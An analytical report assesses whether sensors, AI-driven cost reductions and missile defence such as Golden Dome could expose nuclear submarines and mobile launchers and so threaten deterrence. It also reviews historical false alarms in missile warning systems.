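A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so doubling an instrument's range requires eight times the sensitivity. Existing magnetometers can detect a submarine at about one kilometre. Some developers claim a range of six kilometres for quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure the field. That would require about 216 times the sensitivity, and such an instrument would also pick up far more magnetic noise. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis, concludes that quantum instruments may improve detection, but probably not enough to destabilise deterrence, partly because it is hard to tell a submarine from environmental noise.

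A laser system can shine light into the water and pick up what a submarine's hull scatters back. Stefanick calculates how much power this would take from orbit. The satellite moves at about 7,000 metres per second and needs at least three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide, so the laser must fire about 2,000 times a second. At one joule per pulse, roughly the minimum for a readable return, the laser's average power would be 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the power of the smallest laser weapons. Engineers could perhaps build that. But cloud blocks the laser and covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait, and any other object 10 metres across would look like a submarine.

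Submarines also disturb the water, and the turbulence can spread to the surface and alter small waves there. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a sharp image by combining echoes gathered along a satellite's orbit, can sometimes detect these changes, even at night and through cloud. American and Soviet scientists pursued this idea from the 1970s. A Chinese simulation quoted by Stefanick found that the odds of detection drop steeply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is high. The method is better suited to finding attack submarines moving fast through shallow water.

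Underwater drones could in principle follow a submarine from the moment it leaves port, but their energy supply limits how long they can do so. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system could cover 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour, which is about 12 days of travel, while a missile submarine stays out for months. Drones could take over from one another, but one would have to be waiting wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, which already requires signals too loud to be secret, and finds that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones.

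### The one use of AI that helps

The most recent broad assessment is *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) by Sanchez, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustic sensors, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar signals would improve detection. Sanchez describes even this improvement as "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

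An earlier talk on the subject, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, also covered lasers. Sanchez used estimates accurate to about a factor of ten to check whether the physics allows a useful signal, without modelling any particular device. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors failed because they do not address what limits detection. A better underwater microphone, for example, also picks up the ocean's noise better. Lasers and satellites failed because they would need advances far beyond anything plausible. Such rough estimates are convincing when a technology falls short by a factor of a thousand, but they are less useful for AI and sonar, where Sanchez relied on the algorithm performance reported in the unclassified literature.

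Stefanick reviewed similar work and found that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. They still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they work when the noise changes with season or location. In the deep South China Sea, the noise varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. AI cannot overcome the limit on tracking just by computing more, though it could raise fewer false alarms in the first place.

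Sanchez's result is less reassuring than it first looks, because a rival could improve the software for hydrophones already in the water without being noticed.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick also calculated what a hunt would involve, using assumptions that favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the Chinese or the Russian patrol area. Each keeps to its own 600,000 square kilometres, the United States knows the boundaries, and two American attack submarines search each zone. They hear everything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and move at 10 kilometres per hour. Each pair then sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour and covers its zone in

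$$T = \frac{600{,}000}{400} = 1{,}500 \text{ hours} \approx 63 \text{ days}$$

That would be enough to find a stationary target. A moving one can move into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found it after time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/T}$, which never reaches 1. The chance of having found all five submarines is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after about 180 days, when the chance for each one is 95 percent.

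The same formula suggests that even an incremental improvement could matter a lot. If AI doubled the range at which the hunters could hear a submarine, $T$ would halve, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise from about 10 percent to about 45 percent. This still would not be enough for a disarming strike, because the hunters would have to keep track of each submarine until they found the last one, and the calculation leaves out decoys and any attempt to drive the hunters away. The search would also occupy ten of the roughly 50 attack submarines the US Navy had in 2022. A search for American missile submarines would take about ten times as long, because their patrol areas are about ten times larger.

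An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one out of port. A retired senior US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine this way, because it could not count on finding them once a crisis had begun. Stefanick also considers this the most plausible option, but it requires committing attack submarines to the task in peacetime for as long as the rivalry lasts.

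### Geography and the defender's sensors

American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean and rely on its size to avoid being found. Russian and Chinese submarines are harder to hide because they have been noisier and must pass allies of the United States to reach deep water. Russia and China therefore keep them in "bastions", seas close to home such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where aircraft, surface ships, mines and seabed sensors can protect them.

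Stefanick's central argument is that better sensors help the defenders of a bastion more than they help intruders. A defender can use active sonar freely because its listening posts do not need to hide, can supply them with power from shore, and can keep recording the same water until its software knows what normal sounds like. An intruding submarine must stay silent and take the sea as it finds it. The longer it searches, the more likely it is to pass a sensor. If the defender would find the intruder at an average rate $a$, and the intruder would find the missile submarine at a rate $b$, the chance that the intruder gets caught first is

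$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a defender and an intruder are evenly matched, tripling the defender's sensors raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. If the intruder still manages to trail a submarine, the submarine's captain can lead it over a field of sensors, a tactic the CIA called "delousing" during the Cold War.

Decoys slow the intruder down. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. AI could generate better false sounds, but Stefanick points out that a looped recording of a real submarine already works fairly well, so this too would be an incremental improvement.

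Both countries are building such networks. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer system reaching from the seabed to space, which they say threatens American and allied submarines. By Stefanick's reasoning, it threatens attack submarines that come close to China, which makes Chinese missile submarines safer. It could threaten American missile submarines only if China extended it across the open Pacific. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a warming ocean will change how sound travels and therefore how well every country's submarines can hide.

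Stefanick's analysis covers only the three largest powers. Britain keeps a single nuclear-armed submarine at sea, so an adversary that managed to trail it out of port could track Britain's entire deterrent at sea.

### When the Soviet fleet lost its cover

For part of the Cold War, the US Navy could hear Soviet missile submarines at long range and follow them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Making the submarines quieter by damping the vibration of their machinery was difficult, which left them vulnerable for an extended period, according to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a model application the foundation posted for grant applicants.

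The US advantage in tracking Soviet submarines is strong evidence against assuming that countermeasures always arrive in time. It required good listening equipment and a clumsy opponent, but no exotic physics. Stefanick considers a repeat very unlikely, since Russia's newest boats may be nearly as quiet as America's and the US Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022. The episode also shows that a tracking advantage falls far short of a disarming strike, since the Soviet Union had missiles on land as well and the United States never tried to use its advantage.

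### Searching for trucks from orbit

Satellites can see a mobile launcher when conditions are right, because it isn't hidden by water as a submarine is. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Fully loaded, it weighed about 56 tonnes, just light enough for ordinary Chinese roads.

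Continuous tracking depends on radar satellites, which provide their own illumination and work through cloud, because cameras need daylight and clear skies. One radar mode detects vehicles by how their motion changes the echo, so it loses any truck that stops. Other modes make images that include parked trucks, but they cover less ground as they record more detail.

Revisit time is the time between successive looks at a place. If a truck can travel at speed $v$ and the revisit time is $t$, by the next look it could be anywhere in a circle of area $\pi (vt)^2$. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that the company Planet has 21 camera satellites that pass over a given place six times a day on average, and that it plans to reach 30 times a day. For a truck that drives at 40 kilometres per hour, increasing the passes from six to 30 a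 day would shrink the circle from about 80,000 square kilometres to about 3,200. A ten-minute revisit time would shrink it to about 140 square kilometres.

AI can shrink the area further. A 56-tonne truck has to keep to roads and bridges that can carry it, and needs fuel, crews and somewhere to park. Satellite passes that find nothing also help narrow the search. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a launcher is in a certain valley, and a satellite with a 90 percent chance of detecting it there finds nothing. The chance that it is there falls to about 9 percent, and the search can move elsewhere. Human analysts can work this out for a few launchers, but software could do it for every launcher and every road at once, and update the map after each satellite pass.

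The defender can also take advantage of predictable satellite orbits. A missile launcher's crew can work out when no satellite will be overhead, move the launcher then, and hide it the rest of the time. The Stanton Foundation's example proposal estimates that a gap of tens of minutes lets a launcher move tens of kilometres unseen. After several such moves, the attacker no longer knows where the launcher is and may not find it again for as long as it can stay hidden.

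### Fifty satellites and a few hundred billion dollars

*Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis MacDonald completed at MIT in 2021, modelled the hunt for mobile missiles from detection to attack. MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites, ran repeated simulations of whether they would detect launchers, modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations grew between observations, and planned attacks on forces based on those of real countries. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system, so MacDonald thought it unlikely to do much harm to strategic stability.

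The countermeasures in the Stanton Foundation's example include jammers, simple physical decoys and movement timed to gaps in coverage. Lalwani and Winter-Levy add netting. These work so well because radar is the only sensor that covers wide areas at night and through cloud. If a countermeasure blinds the radar, cameras in orbit cannot replace that coverage.

The cost estimate is the least certain part of MacDonald's result. At $300 billion for 50 satellites, each would cost $6 billion. Fetter and Sankaran note that an early French imaging satellite cost $200 million to build, while each of Planet's satellites costs less than $5 million and takes much sharper images. They also note that launch costs per kilogram have fallen by a factor of more than 40 since the Space Shuttle. The comparison is not exact, because radar satellites need more power than cameras. Still, cheaper constellations,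 perhaps built with the help of AI, could remove cost as an obstacle. Countermeasures would remain an obstacle, because a larger constellation would shorten the gaps in which launchers can move but would not help the attacker tell a launcher from a good decoy.

Li's study of a proposed American radar system reached a similar conclusion about tracking, but a more worrying one about what would follow if tracking succeeded. Li assumed that China had about 20 DF-31 missiles and no early-warning system, and that American submarine missiles would arrive within 14 minutes. On these assumptions, if the United States knew where the launchers had started, it could cover the areas they might reach and destroy all 20, even if they were already moving when the attack began. But Li doubted that the United States would know the starting locations if China took relatively simple precautions, and concluded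 that neither country could be completely confident.

Several of the conditions Li assumed have since changed in China's favour. China now has more missiles and some ability to detect a launch, and the United States deploys about 1,770 warheads in total, whereas Li counted over 3,000 on its missiles alone. But a launcher's survival still depends on how well the attacker has tracked it, because a launcher whose position is known can't drive far enough in 14 minutes to be safe from a large enough salvo.

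### The case that hiding is ending

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making nuclear forces harder to hide. The Stanton Foundation's example places them among pessimists who expect only the largest and most sophisticated arsenals to remain survivable. It objects that they overestimated radar by overlooking the limits of its modes, and that the 21-satellite constellation they analysed would leave significant gaps. These are good objections to that constellation, but the pessimists' broader claim is that sensors keep getting cheaper and more numerous, and that one loss of concealment is enough to leave a government's forces vulnerable.

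Fetter and Sankaran make the most persuasive case for this claim because they consider the technologies in combination. Satellites, autonomous vehicles and machine learning might together allow persistent tracking of submarines, launchers and bombers, even if none could do it alone. If three kinds of sensor each miss a launcher 30 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it less than 3 percent of the time. A decoy that fools the radar must also give off the right heat and behave like a real truck. But the failures are often not independent. For example, a tunnel hides a truck from every satellite, unless one of them detected it going in. Fetter and Sankaran also expect the same technologies to help the defender, with new methods of deception and with communications and warning systems that are harder to destroy.

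Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, went further in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). She predicted that the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would all lose the concealment of their second-strike forces at about the same time, within 20 or 25 years. Commercial satellites and AI would expose mobile missiles, and quantum sensors might expose submarines. Her prediction about mobile missiles is a reasonable extrapolation, although she said little about countermeasures. She presented the exposure of submarines more as a question than a forecast, and it depends on quantum sensing, the technology Sanchez later found least promising.

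Gottemoeller used the term "transparency parity" for the end point, where both sides are equally vulnerable, and suggested that it might even prove stable. The theory of first strikes suggests it would be unstable, because if each rival can disarm the other, both have the means and the motive to strike first.

### Secret performance and untried methods

All these studies use open sources. Navies do not publish how far away their best sonar can detect a submarine, and outsiders learned how well the United States had tracked Soviet submarines largely from later interviews. Published estimates could therefore be too low, but they could also be too high, because researchers using open sources often assume that equipment works perfectly in an opponent's waters. One way around the problem, suggested by the Stanton Foundation's example, is to model an ideal radar limited only by physics, since no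 secret radar can do better. This works for estimating a sensor's range, but not its price or the quality of its software.

The same distinction between physics and engineering helps in judging what more advanced AI might change. It could lower the cost of satellites and extend the endurance of drones, but it will not make seawater transparent to radar or stop a magnetic field from fading with distance. It is hardest to put a limit on how much unrecognised information about submarines is already present in sonar recordings and radar images of the sea. Sanchez's forecast for the coming decades extrapolates from algorithms that people had demonstrated, and a system that could do its own research in ocean physics might find combinations of faint signals that nobody has tried. For this reason, Stefanick still wants the United States to keep testing new sensor concepts, although he considers American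 submarines essentially invulnerable at sea.

If such a method did appear, a navy could put the software on its ships long before its rival could build quieter submarines, so the rival would at first have to rely on decoys, jamming and changes to its patrols.

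## Cost estimates for missile defence and an AI-driven arms build-up

Most studies of submarines and mobile launchers assume today's prices. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI will lower those prices, which is the strongest case that deterrence could become obsolete. To carry out a disarming first strike, an attacker must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale holds that all of this is physically possible but has been too expensive to do at scale. By the mid-2030s, however, AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the state that leads in AI.

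A counterforce strike would depend mostly on missile defence. Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that each of the other steps will probably miss something, and only interceptors can stop missiles from a missed submarine.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to offset one more enemy missile, divided by what the missile cost. The defender is whichever state owns the shield, even if it plans to strike first. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the ratio is ten and the shield is a losing investment. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.1, and the shield's owner could outbuild the enemy.

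But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would bring the ratio only to one, even if every interceptor hit its target. The illustration also holds the enemy's costs fixed, but a rival whose AI is a few months behind would be building cheaper missiles too, so the ratio might hardly change.

### Where a tenfold saving would have to come from

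Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. Take a company within those ranges that spends 40 on research, 21 on administration and 39 on production. If AI removes 90 percent of the first two and none of the third, the total falls from 100 to

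$$0.1 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 21 + 39 \approx 45$$

The example company's saving is a factor of 2.2, and the two companies' ranges give factors from about 1.8 to 2.6. Even if research and administration became free, production costs would limit the example company's saving to a factor of 2.6. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 90 percent, from 39 to about 4.

Pimpale's partial answer is that production costs include a good deal of hidden office work. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for the supplier's research and testing. If the whole 39 went on parts from suppliers with the same split of costs, which is a generous assumption, and AI cut their bills in the same way, the total would fall to about 24, a reduction by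 a factor of 4.2. The factor approaches ten only if the suppliers' suppliers save as much again, and so on down the chain, with almost nothing left over for raw materials or manual work. Pimpale says the forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics, but on these figures it depends on either robotics or something else that makes factories much cheaper.

Both companies also build rockets in small numbers, so research is a large part of their costs. A programme that mass-produced 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over many more units, which would lower the price of each one. Any state with the factories could make that saving, whether or not it led in AI.

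The estimate for a ground-based interceptor has a similar weakness. Pimpale expects the price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but thinks a company like SpaceX could already build it without AI for perhaps a quarter of the current price. AI would then account for roughly a sixfold cut. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would do little to make cheaper. The combined cost of an interceptor and its silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of 3.8. The reduction would be larger if several interceptors shared a silo.

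### Why shooting down missiles is hard

Defences can attack a long-range missile in three phases of flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile's engine is easy to see and it has not yet released any decoys, but an interceptor has to be close to the launch site. In the midcourse phase, warheads and decoys coast through space for about 20 minutes, and they all move alike because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips the decoys away, but the defence has less than 30 seconds to intercept the warheads, and each battery protects only a small area.

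The United States has 44 midcourse interceptors, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of destroying a warhead at 55 percent. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to 96 percent. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, while one surviving submarine could fire dozens of warheads.

Decoys, more than money, are the main obstacle to improving missile defence by buying more interceptors. If every incoming object were a warhead, firing eight interceptors at each of 50 warheads would give about a 92 percent chance of stopping all of them. Those 400 interceptors and their silos would cost about $36 billion at current prices or about $10 billion at Pimpale's, and a superpower could afford either. If each warhead travelled with nine convincing decoys, the same protection would take 4,000 interceptors, at $364 billion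 or $96 billion. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor's sensor would probably fool the next seven.

AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it would need reliable data on decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide or to corrupt by staging misleading missile tests. Pimpale prefers to tell them apart with lasers. A laser pulse would push a light decoy slightly off course but barely deflect a heavy warhead. This method would depend much less on training data, but no country has put such a system into service.

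A missile shield also has to cover every direction, because submarines can fire from almost anywhere. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to intercept because they manoeuvre on the way down, an enemy can attack the shield's satellites, and nuclear weapons that are smuggled in or carried by underwater drones bypass it entirely.

### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit could reach missiles in the boost phase, before the missiles release their decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so most of the interceptors would be out of range at any moment. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes a Congressional Budget Office calculation that firing two shots at each of ten missiles takes 20 interceptors within range, and that keeping 20 within range takes 7,800 in orbit. Air resistance brings each one down after about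 five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 over two decades.

Pimpale assumes a much larger constellation at a much lower price.

| | Pimpale | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 100,000 | 7,800 |
| Missiles engaged at once | 10 | 10 |
| Launch cost per kilogram | $100 | $500 |
| Cost per interceptor | about $0.2 million, with launch | $22 million |
| Total | about $20 billion, without replacements | $743 billion over 20 years |

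Cheaper rockets account for little of the gap between Pimpale's estimate and CBO's, since launch makes up less than 5 percent of CBO's total. Nearly all of the gap comes from the price of the interceptors, which Pimpale puts at $100,000 each but describes as a guess. Even a tenfold cut to CBO's price of about $22 million would leave each interceptor at $2.2 million.

The cost-exchange ratio looks even worse for the defender. A submarine can fire about one missile a minute from the same patch of sea, and each additional missile in the salvo requires a proportionally larger constellation of interceptors. Each extra missile would add $2 billion to the cost of the constellation on Pimpale's numbers, or about $7 billion over 20 years on CBO's numbers after a tenfold cut. A missile costs far less than that, so a weaker state could add missiles to its submarines far more cheaply than the leader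 could add interceptors. Mobile launchers, however, carry one missile each, and if they fire from places far apart, different interceptors in the same constellation can engage their missiles. Pimpale is therefore right that a space layer threatens mobile launchers more than submarines.

Pimpale also concedes that no such shield would stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal. The shield would only have to stop the few dozen missiles left after a successful first strike, so the argument again depends on whether the attacker can find the submarines.

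### What Golden Dome costs so far

The United States is already trying to build such a shield. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and later named it Golden Dome. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes it as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme to put interceptors in orbit.

General Michael A. Guetlein told senators in April that Golden Dome would cost about $185 billion through 2035, of which Congress had appropriated $22.9 billion (Guetlein 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*). He called it "economically untenable" in the long term to defeat cheaper missiles with a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors, and said the programme aimed to turn the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour.

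CBO estimated in May that a shield matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60 percent of it for the space layer. Defense One (2026) reported that the figure drops to $448 billion without that layer, and that Guetlein said boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein responded to the higher estimates by saying that outsiders take the price of an old system and multiply it. He may be partly right, but CBO's total and the Pentagon's also cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has not published its design, so CBO had to base its estimate on one of its own.

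The shield's purpose matters as much as its price. In the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defence, listed accidental, unauthorised, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks as the ones it is meant to counter. He did not list a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack. This is unlikely to reassure Moscow or Beijing, because a shield big enough to stop North Korea's whole force might also stop whatever remained of China's after an American first strike.

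*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported in August that Golden Dome's first large tests checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion to work on space interceptors and wants a demonstration by 2028. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that lawmakers and analysts at a September hearing still felt uninformed about what the system would do. CBO had received its first briefing from the programme five days before the hearing. Work was continuing in November, but *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) quotes a former defence official who doubted that the programme would survive a change of president.

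These projections cannot establish that the shield would work. Nobody can test it against a real Russian salvo with real Russian decoys, and a $100,000 interceptor is poor value if it misses. The projections also cannot include the cost of a weapon that AI has yet to invent, which might make interceptors irrelevant by favouring either attack or defence.

### Fast research, slow armies

AI's abilities are growing quickly. Pimpale cites a benchmark from the evaluation group METR on which the length of tasks AI can complete has been rising exponentially. Armed forces absorb new technology much more slowly because, as Perry World House explains, they gain an advantage from it mostly by working it into their training, doctrine and routines.

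Better AI models also speed up only part of a weapons programme. Suppose a five-year programme spends three years on design and two on testing and construction. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 2.3 years, and no improvement in AI alone can bring it below two. The Next Generation Interceptor, the planned replacement for the current American interceptor, ran 18 months late because of motor problems (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Pimpale accepts that experiments and production lines will limit how fast the shield can be built, and allows three to five years to build it.

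America's lead in AI is only about seven months, so China would match the AI that designed the shield well before the shield was finished. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires the lead to grow to several years. The lead might grow if AI that speeds up AI research helps the leader most. A seven-month lead would also matter more if AI progress sped up. But America could not hide thousands of interceptors in orbit, and Pimpale estimates that a threatened state could cover the roads its launchers use with metal mesh and fabric in weeks to months.

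### What the weaker state can do

A state that sees its deterrent weakening can build more weapons, as the Soviet Union did in response to American missile defences. Pimpale expects this to work only until the leading state's costs fall far enough, but the figures for submarine salvos suggest it would work for longer.

The weaker state could also seek a treaty limiting interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that a leader whose advantage was growing would sign without getting something in return, perhaps mineral rights, market access or claims in space, and advises the weaker state to settle early because the terms will get worse. The leader would also need to back its promise, and Pimpale suggests that it deposit recent missile designs or AI models, which the weaker state would receive if the leader cheated. But old designs probably could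 not restore a lost deterrent in time.

A weaker state could instead threaten the leader's AI projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Any state seeking dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it would hold back. For the weaker side, corrupting a training run costs far less than matching the leader's arsenal, and it may stop short of war.

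Pimpale points out that sabotage has to come early, because wrecking a data centre does not disable interceptors already in orbit. MAIM also lacks the clear trigger of nuclear deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, but a government would have to judge from outside how close a secret research project was to success, and could easily act too soon or too late. The threat of sabotage also depends on the nuclear deterrent it is supposed to protect, since the saboteur's nuclear weapons are the main thing stopping the victim from retaliating with full force.

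The quickest response is to put missiles on higher alert, which requires no treaty, new weapons or AI. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. A government that wanted to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones landed would have to decide in less than 10 minutes, using whatever sensor data it had.

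## The record of false alarms and what automated warning would change

A leader with less than ten minutes to decide on a response has no time to check the warning independently. American and Soviet systems have both signalled attacks that were not happening. As far as outsiders know, people caught every error before anyone fired. Declassified memos describe almost minute by minute how two of the American errors were caught.

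### From exhaust plume to president

Satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. The Senate investigation report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls this pairing a fundamental feature of the American system. Because the two kinds of sensor detect different things, an event that sets off a false alarm in one is unlikely to do so in the other. Both send data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, and some sensors also send data directly to other command posts.

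Officers then confer in up to three stages. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data, and the NORAD commander judges whether there is a threat. If there might be a threat, senior officers join a threat assessment conference, which also starts precautions such as preparing aircraft to escape. The president joins the third stage, a missile attack conference, which nobody had ever convened as of October 1980.

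According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, satellites provided 25 to 30 minutes of warning, long-range radars about 15, and a system for detecting submarine-launched missiles three to seven. Today's times are similar. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, gives 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a missile launched from a submarine.

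The table below turns these figures into a rough timeline. It assumes that officers need six minutes after the first alert, about as long as they took in 1979, and also wait for radar confirmation. It allows another five minutes to send the order and get missiles out of their silos.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile fired from close by |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert | minute 2 | minute 2 |
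| Radar confirmation | minute 15 | minute 5 |
| Officers complete their assessment | minute 15 | minute 8 |
| Last moment for an order | minute 25 | minute 5 |
| Impact | minute 30 | minute 10 |
| Decision time | 10 minutes | none |

Finding and briefing the president would use up some of the ten minutes. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, once received a call about a supposed missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

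A government with a secure second strike does not have to decide in that time. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonation, or after the whole attack.

### Two errors inside American computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had entered the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter of how officers recognised the error. Within a minute, staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm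 in under six minutes. NORAD nevertheless sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard.

According to the National Security Archive, the scenario came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Most retellings instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

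A faulty 46-cent circuit caused the false alarms of 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The circuit began changing some of the zeros to twos, and on 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds.

On 3 June the false display lasted about half an hour. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that SAC's count rose quickly from two missiles to 200, and that SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed.

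Hart and Goldwater found that officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. NORAD's own screens were normal, and it had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close the incident. But convening one automatically triggered precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

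Engineers installed a software patch to catch any repeat. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The patch failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of everything it sent out.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. In testimony four years after its report, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view fits the details better, since starting engines is far short of firing and nobody proposed to fire. But the senators also raised the harder question of whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

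### Sunlight and a research rocket

In the false alarms of 1983 and 1995, the sensors detected something real, but people or computers misidentified it.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. Soviet radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to double that. The system reported one American launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false alarms. Near the equinox, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite lined up. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background sunlight, but that night the angle allowed the reflected sunlight to reach the satellite.

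Petrov decided the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he also distrusted the new system, and the radars had not confirmed any launch. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes him as deciding not to report the launches to his superiors, but Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled callers asking him for more information.

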